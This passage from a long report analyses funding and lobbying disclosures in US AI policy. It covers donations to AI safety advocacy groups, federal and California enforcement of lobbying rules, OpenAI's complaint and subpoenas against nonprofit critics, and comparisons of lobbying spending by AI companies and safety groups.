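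Searchers can also attribute too much money to the Action Fund. The Center for AI Safety, its sister charity with almost the same name, received a recommendation of $1,146,000 in the 2024 round. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* records another $1 million from Tallinn to the charity that year. Crediting all three grants to the Action Fund would give $3,767,000, which is more than its total revenue.

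The Action Fund's tax return shows little connection between the two organisations. In it, the Action Fund said it was not related to any other organisation. That may be correct even though Dan Hendrycks led both, because the tax definition depends on legal control. The accounts also include $98,798 in donated services and facilities but don't name who provided them.

If Tallinn lives outside the United States, the Action Fund may also have had to name him in its federal lobbying filings. He supplied 83 percent of its revenue in one year, which would appear to meet the LDA's test for naming foreign funders even if he took no part in the lobbying. Any such disclosure would be in the Fund's registration or a later update to it.

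### Tracing Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI's largest known grant appears in the funder's tax return. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which compiles grants from the funder's filings, lists a $2,948,728 grant to ARI for general support. That is 56 percent of the $5,244,469 in revenue that ARI reported for 2024.

Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but this appears to be a labelling error. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* counts 29 grants totalling $16.8 million for 2024, and the 29 grants that Kindora labels 2025 have the same total. Impala, another database, also dates the grant to 2024. However, Impala's automated summary lists Open Philanthropy Action Fund's giving to ARI as $16.8 million, which is the funder's total for all 29 recipients and more than three times ARI's revenue.

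The grant also closely matches the $3 million over two years listed on Open Philanthropy's website. The difference of about $51,000 is probably an accounting adjustment, because organisations often record money promised for later years at slightly below its face value.

ARI counted multi-year promises as revenue straight away, so the 56 percent figure does not show what share of ARI's work in 2024 Open Philanthropy paid for. According to Siviq's data, donors still owed ARI $3.1 million at the end of that year. If the Open Philanthropy grant was still entirely unpaid, other donors and ARI's savings covered all of the $2.6 million that ARI spent in 2024.

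Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI is easy to confuse with a second grant it recommended, of $3 million over two years, for ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. The two organisations' finances overlap, and ARI owed the charity $110,283 at the end of 2024. Both grants count toward Open Philanthropy's total funding for the pair, but only the first counts toward ARI's revenue.

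### From funding to control

A group that gets most of its money from one donor has good reason to keep that donor happy, but this does not mean the donor decides which bills the group supports.

Board seats would be stronger evidence of control. None of the three directors listed on ARI's 2024 return (Carson, Gastfriend and Thomas Adelson) was a director of Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not list Tallinn among its directors, officers and senior staff for 2023 or 2024. Restrictions on how a group may spend a grant would also be evidence, but the large grants to both groups were for general support, which lets them choose their own projects.

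SFF's procedure places outside recommenders between Tallinn and the groups he funds. They estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Software divides the money using those estimates, which the recommenders revise after discussion. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender and can change the final amounts. In 2024, six recommenders on the main track accounted for $1,508,000 of the Action Fund's $1,621,000.

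None of this rules out informal influence. A funder can tell a group by phone that it dislikes a bill, and a group can guess what will help its next grant application. Neither would appear in a tax return. Emails, grant agreements or accounts from former staff would be better evidence.

### The Washington Examiner's report on Anthropic's allies

On 17 September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about the possible harms of AI. The report covers the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, among others. Tarbell pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms and is not a lobbying group.

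Three days earlier, Bass (2026) had made the same argument in detail on X. Bass wrote that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months before. According to Bass, Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network that includes Tarbell and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bass concluded that these groups cannot afford to let Anthropic fail, and that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

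#### Which links the records support

The argument depends on who counts as an ally. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. SFF's 2024 list shows $520,000 from Tallinn for Tarbell's fellowship and $204,000 for METR. These are financial links, but the money came from an investor, not from Anthropic.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have funded political work more directly. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, and Amodei donated $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

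Other links are personal. Carson is president of ARI and co-founded Public First Action. Holden Karnofsky, a director of Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2024, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. These ties create a conflict of interest that readers should know about, but they do not show that anyone gave money or instructions.

| Claimed link | Evidence |
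|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave ARI $2.9 million | The giver's tax return |
| Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC | Election filings |
| Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million | The company's announcements |
| Tallinn funded Tarbell, METR and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SFF's published lists |
| Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares worth over $7.7 billion | Bass's post; the foundation's Form 990-PF could confirm the holding |
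| Leaders of funders, safety groups and Anthropic know one another | Shared posts and family ties |
| Anthropic or its investors decide what the groups publish | None in the filings or grant lists |

Bass's "payroll" claim goes well beyond this evidence. A foundation that owns a company's shares has an interest in the company's success, and its grantees benefit if its endowment grows. But for the claim to hold, a grantee would have to know this, expect its own work to affect the share price, and slant that work accordingly. Tax returns cannot show whether any of this happened.

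#### Other explanations

The same pattern would appear if the donors believed that AI is dangerous. Someone with that belief might invest in a company that promises to develop AI carefully and also pay for research, journalism and lobbying on the risks. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which fits this explanation better than a plan to promote Anthropic.

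Some of the grants also fit poorly with a plan to protect Anthropic. SFF's 2023 results include $20,000 for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, and its 2024 list includes $31,000 for the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies. These sums are small compared with the grants to Tarbell, so they are only weak evidence against central direction.

#### How Tarbell replies

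Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, answered similar criticism in an earlier Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Crosson said that Tarbell "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. Tarbell says it does not choose fellows for their ideology. When NBC published one fellow's work, it disclosed that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

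Crosson's reply addresses the charge that donors control individual stories. Critics can argue more modestly that if donors pay for more reporters on AI, newspapers will probably publish more about AI, including its risks, even if every reporter is completely free. This fairly describes what the donors are paying for, and it applies equally to philanthropists who fund reporting on health or the climate.

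#### Adding up a donor's whole budget

Other critics have tried to measure the entire network. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from a conservative advocacy group, attributes $5.9 billion in past giving and $37.8 billion in pledges to effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic. These totals are a poor measure of AI lobbying because the donors support many other causes. For example, Open Philanthropy Action Fund's 2024 return lists $16.8 million in grants. A little over a fifth of that money went to AI-related work, mostly to ARI, while the largest grant, $6.4 million, went to a criminal justice group. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of the Bull Moose report deceptive.

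A group's origins alone can also raise suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of President Trump's allies wondered whether Humans First, a campaign for government approval of powerful AI models, was "astroturf" (a fake grassroots movement). They doubted it because effective altruists had helped start it. That early involvement is a good reason to ask who pays for the campaign now, but more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter, and their support could be sincere whoever pays.

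Groups that publish their donors are easier to criticize over their funding. In Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, responded to a request for comment by attacking Transformer's funding from Open Philanthropy and Tarbell. Tarbell does publish Transformer, and readers should bear that in mind when they use Transformer's reporting on AI money. They can do so because Transformer and Tarbell publish a full list of their donors, which Build American AI does not do.

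## Who checks the filings and what happens after a complaint

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House must review federal lobbying reports and ask filers in writing to correct errors, but only the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, part of the Department of Justice, can enforce the law. In California, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) investigates complaints about lobbying reports and imposes fines.

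### How federal enforcement works

GAO describes the federal process in four steps:

1. When a registrant misses a report, the Senate or House office writes to it.
2. If the registrant does not respond appropriately within 60 days, the office refers the case to the US Attorney.
3. The US Attorney's staff check whether the report has arrived in the meantime. If it hasn't, they contact the registrant by email, letter or telephone.
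4. If they hear nothing for another 60 days, the US Attorney decides whether to bring a civil or criminal case.

The process is slow compared with the life of a bill. Most referrals reach the US Attorney within six months of the filing deadline. If an AI group failed to file the report due on 20 October 2026, the referral might arrive in April 2027, and the second 60 days would end in June.

#### Penalties

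Under the LDA, anyone who knowingly fails to correct a defective report within 60 days of a notice, or who knowingly breaks any other part of the law, faces a civil fine of up to $200,000 per violation. Someone who violates the law "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years. The Clerk of the U.S. House also points filers to a separate law that makes it a crime to lie to the government about something important.

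Penalties apply only to those who "knowingly" break the rules, so a group that honestly misjudges how much of its director's time counts as lobbying, and corrects the report when asked, is unlikely to face one.

#### Actual cases

The US Attorney's Office told GAO it had taken no civil or criminal enforcement actions against lobbyists in 2025. The Department of Justice has never prosecuted anyone for leaving a criminal conviction off a lobbying report, which has been illegal since January 2019.

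Earlier cases were rare. In 2015 the Carmen Group, a Washington lobbying firm, agreed to pay $125,000 to settle a lawsuit over missing reports. In 2020 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who had served prison time over an earlier corruption scandal, with failing to register, and he agreed to plead guilty. The charge accompanied a cryptocurrency fraud case and did not come from the routine review of filings.

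#### The backlog of referrals

The US Attorney's Office received 12,391 referrals for missing quarterly or contribution reports for filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases. Filers submit roughly 107,000 quarterly and contribution reports a year, so if earlier years were similar, the referrals equal about 1 percent of the decade's filings.

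The other 54 percent include cases that don't involve secret lobbying. Staff close about a tenth of referrals because they cannot find the lobbyist, and many others concern individuals who no longer work for the firm that listed them. One person can also account for many referrals, because each missing report counts separately. If someone has more than ten referrals and still seems to be lobbying, the office calls them a chronic offender and assigns an investigator. If the person seems to have stopped lobbying, the office suspends enforcement.

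In February 2026 the office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and it brought in lawyers as needed. A full-time investigator had retired in 2025, and the office planned to hire a replacement. Officials told GAO that their resources were adequate. They also said that lobbyists had responded faster since the office began sending automatic emails in 2025, though the office does not track response times.

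Referrals concern missing reports, so a report filed on time with poor information gets much less attention. The American Security Fund's lobbying firm listed 20 expired measures in October 2025 and still listed most of them the following April. If either congressional office had noticed, it had not got the firm to remove those by then.

### What GAO's audit found

GAO checks the quality of reports once a year. For the audit it published on 30 June 2026, it drew a random sample of 101 from 71,497 quarterly reports covering July 2024 to June 2025. It excluded reports that showed no lobbying or less than $5,000 in income or expenses. GAO then interviewed the filers and asked for documents supporting what they had reported.

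| Part of the report | Reports with documents supporting all of it |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94 percent |
| Issue codes | 87 percent |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84 percent of those that reported it |
| Lobbying of the House | 82 percent of those that reported it |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81 percent of those that reported any |
| Names of lobbyists | 80 percent |

These estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for federal agencies. In about 2 percent of the reports with financial documents, the reported figure differed from the documents by $10,000 or more.

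The law does not require lobbyists to keep records, and the official guidance only recommends keeping them for six years, so a missing document does not mean that the report was false. Documents that the filer does provide are limited evidence that the report was accurate. A lobbying firm can produce an invoice that the client paid, but a nonprofit with its own lobbyists may have only a spreadsheet showing how it estimated their time. Reviewers can use the spreadsheet to check the arithmetic, but not whether the estimate was right.

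The GAO audit compared the broad issue codes with the documents but did not test the list of bills, which is often the part readers care about most. A report full of expired bills could therefore pass.

#### Where GAO had outside evidence

GAO could check disclosures of criminal convictions, past government jobs and political contributions against sources that the filers did not control. None of the 247 lobbyists in the sampled quarterly reports had disclosed a conviction, and GAO's search of criminal records found none that they should have disclosed. GAO did find that filers had omitted some past government jobs and political contributions.

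GAO searched firms' websites and LegiStorm, a commercial database of congressional staff, for lobbyists' past government jobs. It estimated that about 22 percent of quarterly reports, plus or minus 9 percentage points, may not have properly disclosed these jobs. A filing may therefore omit that an AI group's lobbyist used to work for a senator, so it helps to look up the lobbyist's career as well.

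GAO compared 160 half-yearly political contribution reports with FEC records. At least one contribution was missing from 10 of the 80 reports that listed contributions and from 4 of the 80 that listed none. Because reports that list no contributions are much more common, GAO weighted the two groups and estimated that 7 percent of all contribution reports were incomplete.

Most of these errors were probably careless. Filers amended all 14 incomplete contribution reports after GAO contacted them, although one still left out a contribution. Filers also amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports, three of them before GAO had interviewed anyone. But GAO contacts few filers. A group that files one report a quarter has roughly a 1 in 180 chance of being in the sample in any year.

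#### Groups that never registered

GAO did not look for organisations that should have registered but didn't, or check whether registered organisations reported all their lobbying, because the law doesn't require GAO to do either. Its 94 percent figure therefore applies only to organisations that already file, and is no basis for estimating how many others are breaking the law.

GAO's sample would miss a group that lawfully stays unregistered by keeping every employee below the 20 percent threshold, as well as a group that has a full-time lobbyist and breaks the law by not registering. The reminder letters don't help distinguish the two, because the Senate and House offices can tell that a quarterly report is late only if the group has registered.

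If a group that breaks the law this way is caught, it will probably be because a rival, a journalist or a former employee reported it. Rivals have the strongest incentive to look for violations, but also to exaggerate what they find.

### How California handles complaints

The FPPC accepts complaints from the public, including anonymous ones. According to the FPPC's *2025 Annual Report*, its Enforcement Division investigates when it has enough information to believe that someone has broken the Political Reform Act. It can close a case by finding no violation, send a warning letter, or seek a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. A warning letter carries no fine but may count against the recipient in a later case.

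Fines for late lobbying reports are usually far below that maximum. In two recent cases, the FPPC fined Charlotte's Web, a hemp products company, $425 and a transport workers' union $320. Each was a lobbyist employer that had filed one quarterly report late. The group in the earlier worked example paid its contract lobbyist $6,000 a month, so a fine of this size would add little to the cost of a campaign.

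The fines also come late. Both cases have 2026 case numbers but concern organisations registered for the 2019–2020 legislative session. If the FPPC took as long to act on a late lobbying report on SB 53, it would impose the fine in about 2031.

Accusations of unreported lobbying can also turn out to be wrong. In 2023 someone accused the director of the Coalition of California Welfare Rights Organizations of lobbying for the group without reporting all of it, and did not have to give a name. The FPPC's *No Action Closure Letter* (2025) told the director in June 2025, about two years later, that investigators had disproved the allegations.

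### OpenAI's complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The best-known lobbying complaint about AI in California came from OpenAI, which wanted to know who was paying its critics. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was trying to restructure its for-profit business. KQED reported that a California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the change. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) supported the bill.

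OpenAI suspected Elon Musk was behind CANI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later started a rival company, xAI, and was suing to stop the restructuring. In a letter about the bill, OpenAI's lawyer argued that CANI was repeating the case Musk had made in court. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reported on 1 May that CANI denied any link. By then, the bill's author had amended it so that it no longer threatened OpenAI's plans.

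Similar arguments are weak evidence of shared funding, because people with no connection to Musk were making the same case. In December 2024, a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI that its founding documents permanently dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. Anyone who opposed the restructuring would probably have raised the same point.

In July 2025 OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate CANI immediately. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, accused the group of "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI alleged that CANI had failed to disclose lobbying payments, misstated who led it, and hidden ties to Musk. OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the group about its funding.

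It is not clear whether or how the FPPC resolved the complaint. Without a finding, the allegations remain one side's account of an opponent.

#### What the complaint could have revealed

Even if the FPPC had upheld every allegation about the reports, it might not have identified CANI's donors. A lobbyist employer reports the money it spends, not the money it receives, so the usual remedy would be a corrected report and a fine. There are two exceptions:

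- If CANI was a lobbying coalition in the legal sense, it had to list what each member paid. Its name does not settle whether it was one.
- If a donor paid $5,000 or more in a quarter specifically for lobbying on AB 501, the donor arguably had to file a report too. This would have applied to Musk as much as to anyone else.

In an investigation, the FPPC can go beyond the forms by subpoenaing bank records and questioning witnesses, but it does so to decide whether someone broke the law. Ties to Musk would not in themselves violate the Political Reform Act, because a billionaire may legally fund a group that lobbies against a competitor.

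In early 2026 OpenAI also asked the FPPC to investigate the tech connections of Alexander Oldham, who had proposed two ballot measures on AI. Oldham is the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. He called the connection a coincidence and withdrew both measures in February, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Ballot measures fall under California's campaign law rather than its lobbying rules, and campaign law requires committees to name their donors.

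### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While its complaint was before the FPPC, OpenAI was using subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit to ask other groups who funded them. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI and received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants to local groups.

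#### What a subpoena can compel

A subpoena in a lawsuit can uncover much more than a disclosure form does. In a federal case like Musk's, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first, even to people who are not part of the case. It can demand donors' names, bank records, contracts and private emails, as long as they are relevant to a claim or defence and the burden of producing them is proportionate.

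If the recipient of a subpoena objects in writing by the deadline, it can withhold the documents until the other side gets a court order. The recipient can also ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena.

Advocacy groups can also invoke in their defence the freedom of association that protected the NAACP's members. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, the federal appeals court for California limited access to a campaign's internal messages. Once a group shows that disclosure would probably discourage people from associating with it, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is carefully tailored.

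| | Lobbying report | FPPC investigation | Subpoena in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The group, because the law requires it | The FPPC, often after a complaint | A party to the lawsuit |
| Can it reveal ordinary donors? | Rarely | Yes, if they matter to a possible violation | Yes, if they matter to the lawsuit |
| Can it reach private emails? | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
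| Who sees the answers? | Everyone | Investigators, and the public if the case leads to a penalty | The other side, and the public if the documents become evidence in open court |

A subpoena is a poor substitute for public disclosure. OpenAI could have learned the name of every donor to a group without voters or legislators learning any of them, particularly if the judge ordered both sides to keep the documents confidential.

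#### What OpenAI asked for

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena from OpenAI. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that the company wanted to know about all the group's funding, not just any from Musk, including when each donor gave and how much. OpenAI also asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

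OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the dispute with Musk. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. O'Leary complained in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

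O'Leary had a point, because public records rarely show who funds a group that lobbies. If Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that would have been relevant to both OpenAI's defence and legislators.

The breadth of the requests is harder to justify. OpenAI could have asked each group only about money from Musk, his companies and his foundation. A lawyer might reply that only a full list would reveal a donor who gave through an intermediary to stay hidden. That argument could support a request for the names of large donors, but it does little to explain why OpenAI needed the amount of every gift, or a small nonprofit's messages to legislators about a safety bill.

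#### How the groups answered

The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode denied receiving money from Musk, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six of the seven subpoenaed groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh, apparently Encode, had only filed a brief supporting Musk and denied any contact with him.

Encode made its complaint public in October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's conduct "paranoid lawfare" and wrote that the company had asked about Encode's funders and its communications with Musk. Calvin answered that Encode had no communications with Musk.

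Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said the company had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena, as OpenAI did with Calvin, was standard practice. Even if both statements are true, the subpoenas could have discouraged Encode from lobbying. A company with a large legal department can send a subpoena with little effort, while three staff members have to stop other work to answer it.

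Some recipients reported harm, including insurers refusing to cover them. Such harm is more concrete than the general fear of retaliation that donors often cite when asking to stay anonymous, and a court could treat it as evidence that disclosure discourages people from associating with a group. But the harm came from being drawn into a lawsuit, not from the publication of donors' names. A public register mandatory for all groups might even have reduced the burden, because OpenAI would have had less to ask.

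#### How the courts ruled

No court appears to have ruled on the nonprofit subpoenas. The nearest decision came on 29 August 2025, when a magistrate judge in the case blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge said questions about the offer, and about any part Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played in it, would have to wait.

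Some of the nonprofit subpoenas also covered every communication that mentioned Meta or Zuckerberg. The same reasoning might have delayed those requests, at least where they concerned the offer. It would not have protected the groups from questions about money from Musk, which had a clearer connection to the case.

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had filed it too late, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. A subpoena depends on the case it belongs to, so OpenAI would then have had little prospect of getting donor names from a group that had refused to give them, unless it already had a court order or an appeal revived the case.

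## Safety groups and AI companies compared in the federal filings

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together reported about $16.7 million in federal lobbying. ARI's total since April 2024 is at most $2.81 million. The companies spend far more, but their totals include lobbying on taxes, privacy and many other issues besides AI. Anthropic also supports some of the laws that safety groups want.

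### What the companies reported

The table uses each company's own quarterly total, which under the rules already includes what it paid outside firms. Most figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's comes from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from LegiList, a site that copies official filings.

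Microsoft's first-quarter figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting its second-quarter figure from a half-year total of roughly $5 million. That total comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. The lobbyist counts come from Public Citizen. A dash means that none of these sources gives a separate figure.

| Company | Lobbyists who reported work on AI, 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
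|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 55 | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | 45 | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Microsoft | 63 | About $2.3 million | $2.69 million | – |
| Anthropic | 28 or fewer | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | – |
| Nvidia | 28 | – | $1.25 million | – |
| OpenAI | 28 or fewer | About $1 million | $1.2 million | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 42 | – | – | – |

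Most of the growth in spending since 2025 came from the newer companies. Anthropic spent $3.13 million in 2025, with quarterly totals of $360,000, $920,000 (after a small correction), $1.01 million and $840,000. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million over the same six months, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

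The totals for Meta and Microsoft are the least useful for measuring AI lobbying because Meta's reports also cover privacy, encryption and children's safety online, and Microsoft's also cover tax and software patents. OpenAI and Anthropic work almost entirely on AI, so their totals make a fairer comparison with a safety group's.

Anthropic reported its lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026 under Method A, which excludes state and grassroots lobbying. Most of the other figures come from press reports that do not give the method, so some of those totals may include such lobbying.

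#### Published totals that count fees twice

Several published figures are higher than those in the companies' own reports. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, but the company reported $840,000. The extra $260,000 is probably income that outside firms reported and that Anthropic had already included in its own total. The article's figure of $210,000 for 2023 is probably right, because Anthropic filed no reports of its own until 2024 and only its outside firms reported the earlier work.

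According to an article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The company's reported total of $1.56 million already includes that amount, which makes up almost a third of it. Adding the two figures would count the $490,000 twice and give $2.05 million.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, appears to have the same problem. It puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. This implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million. If fees to outside firms inflated both quarters by the same proportion, the correct third-quarter figure is about $5.4 million. The upward trend would still hold, because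 POGO calculated both totals the same way.

Issue One puts second-quarter lobbying spending at $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google. Their figures for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic agree, so Issue One does not seem to have added outside firms' income to every company's total. It may have included Alphabet subsidiaries that file separately, as Public Citizen did when it combined Waymo, the self-driving car company, with Google in its lobbyist count.

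Issue One calculated that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. A line under its headline mistakenly assigns the whole sum to April to June, but Issue One had already counted $20 million for January to March in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

### What the safety groups reported

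Legis1 (2026), a company that sells political data, reported that ARI had spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying since April 2024. It also listed ARI's payments to three outside firms: $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. ARI has its own lobbyists, so the spending it reports should already include this $980,000. If Legis1 added the firms' income to that spending, it counted the $980,000 twice, and the correct total is $1.83 million.

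ARI reported spending $230,000 under Method A in the third quarter of 2024, according to U.S. Senate records. The Legis1 figure seems to cover seven or eight quarters, so $2.81 million would mean an average of $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter, and $1.83 million would mean $230,000 to $260,000. The lower range is closer to the one known report, but ARI may have increased its spending after 2024.

| Group | Known federal total | Period | Main uncertainty |
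|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | $1.83 million to $2.81 million | From April 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026 | Whether the higher figure counts outside firms twice |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $270,000 to $490,000 | 2024 | Whether the group's own reports include all its outside firms |
| American Security Fund | About $30,000 | Third quarter of 2025 | Covers only one of its two firms |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $110,000 or $220,000 | Second quarter of 2026 | Whether two reports describe the same work |

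Open Philanthropy Action Fund mainly funds other groups, but it also lobbies in its own name. A separate Legis1 (2026) article found two reports for the second quarter of 2026 from one firm, Kyle House Group, each showing $110,000 and four lobbyists. A firm normally files one report per client each quarter, so the second may be a correction of the first. It is also unclear whether the work concerned AI, since the fund supports many other causes and Legis1 found no area of interest in either report.

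In the third quarter of 2024, ARI reported spending $230,000 and Anthropic $220,000. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending had grown ninefold. Even if ARI averaged $400,000 a quarter, Anthropic spent almost five times that average in the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI three times and Meta 15 times.

### Counting lobbyists instead of dollars

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted lobbyists instead of money, so it did not have to divide up spending. Its February 2026 study searched the House's lobbying data for 2020 to 2025 and flagged any report that mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms, such as "facial recognition". About 90 percent of the lobbyists it found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

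The search found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Their share of all federal lobbyists rose from 11 percent to 26 percent. The number of clients more than tripled, from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. AI safety groups account for only part of the other 1,094, which also include unions, universities and other advocacy organisations. Companies and their trade groups also made up 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, including all of the top 30.

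#### What the count can and cannot show

One mention of AI in a year was enough to count, so the study is a better measure of how widespread AI lobbying was than of how much effort went into it. The counts are also smaller than the companies' full lobbying teams. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had 86 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 55 whom Public Citizen linked to AI in 2025.

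Public Citizen acknowledged that the keywords would also miss a company that lobbied for data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure". Some efforts to influence policy don't appear in lobbying data. For example, a consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents the Data Center Coalition in talks over the rules of the electricity market that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C.

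The most important limit of a count like Public Citizen's is that some corporate lobbyists favor regulation. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that a songwriters' association, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both have pressed for copyright protection against AI companies. Such a count puts a record company lobbying to restrict AI training on the same side as a developer lobbying against the restriction.

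Many other clients use AI rather than develop it. Software companies made up about 30 percent of the corporate pairs, and the rest came from industries such as health care, finance and defence. The American Hospital Association had 28 lobbyists working on AI, as many as Nvidia. Hospitals might oppose rules on how they use AI while wanting stricter rules for the companies that sell it to them.

Public Citizen, which wants strong regulation and opposes a federal ban on state AI laws, concluded that the surge in lobbyists had "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But a count of lobbyists cannot show why Congress failed to act. Legis1 notes that Congress also twice rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, although much of the industry supported one. Eileen O'Grady, who co-wrote the study, argued more narrowly in the investigative news site Sludge (2026) that corporate lobbyists should not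 dictate AI policy, especially when the public strongly favours regulation. The 82 percent figure supports her concern about whom legislators hear from most, but it does not show that those lobbyists all asked for the same thing.

#### Why dollar estimates for AI are rough

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Anyone making such an estimate has to either count the full amount in each relevant report or use some rule to assign part of it to AI work.

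One rule is to divide a report's total equally among its issue codes, as Congress.wiki does in its rankings of issues, but this can be arbitrary. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers seven issue codes, so each would get about $281,000. The health page, which has a single line about AI in health care, would get as much as the computing page or the science page, which both carry the same long list of bills and topics.

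### What each side's filings leave out

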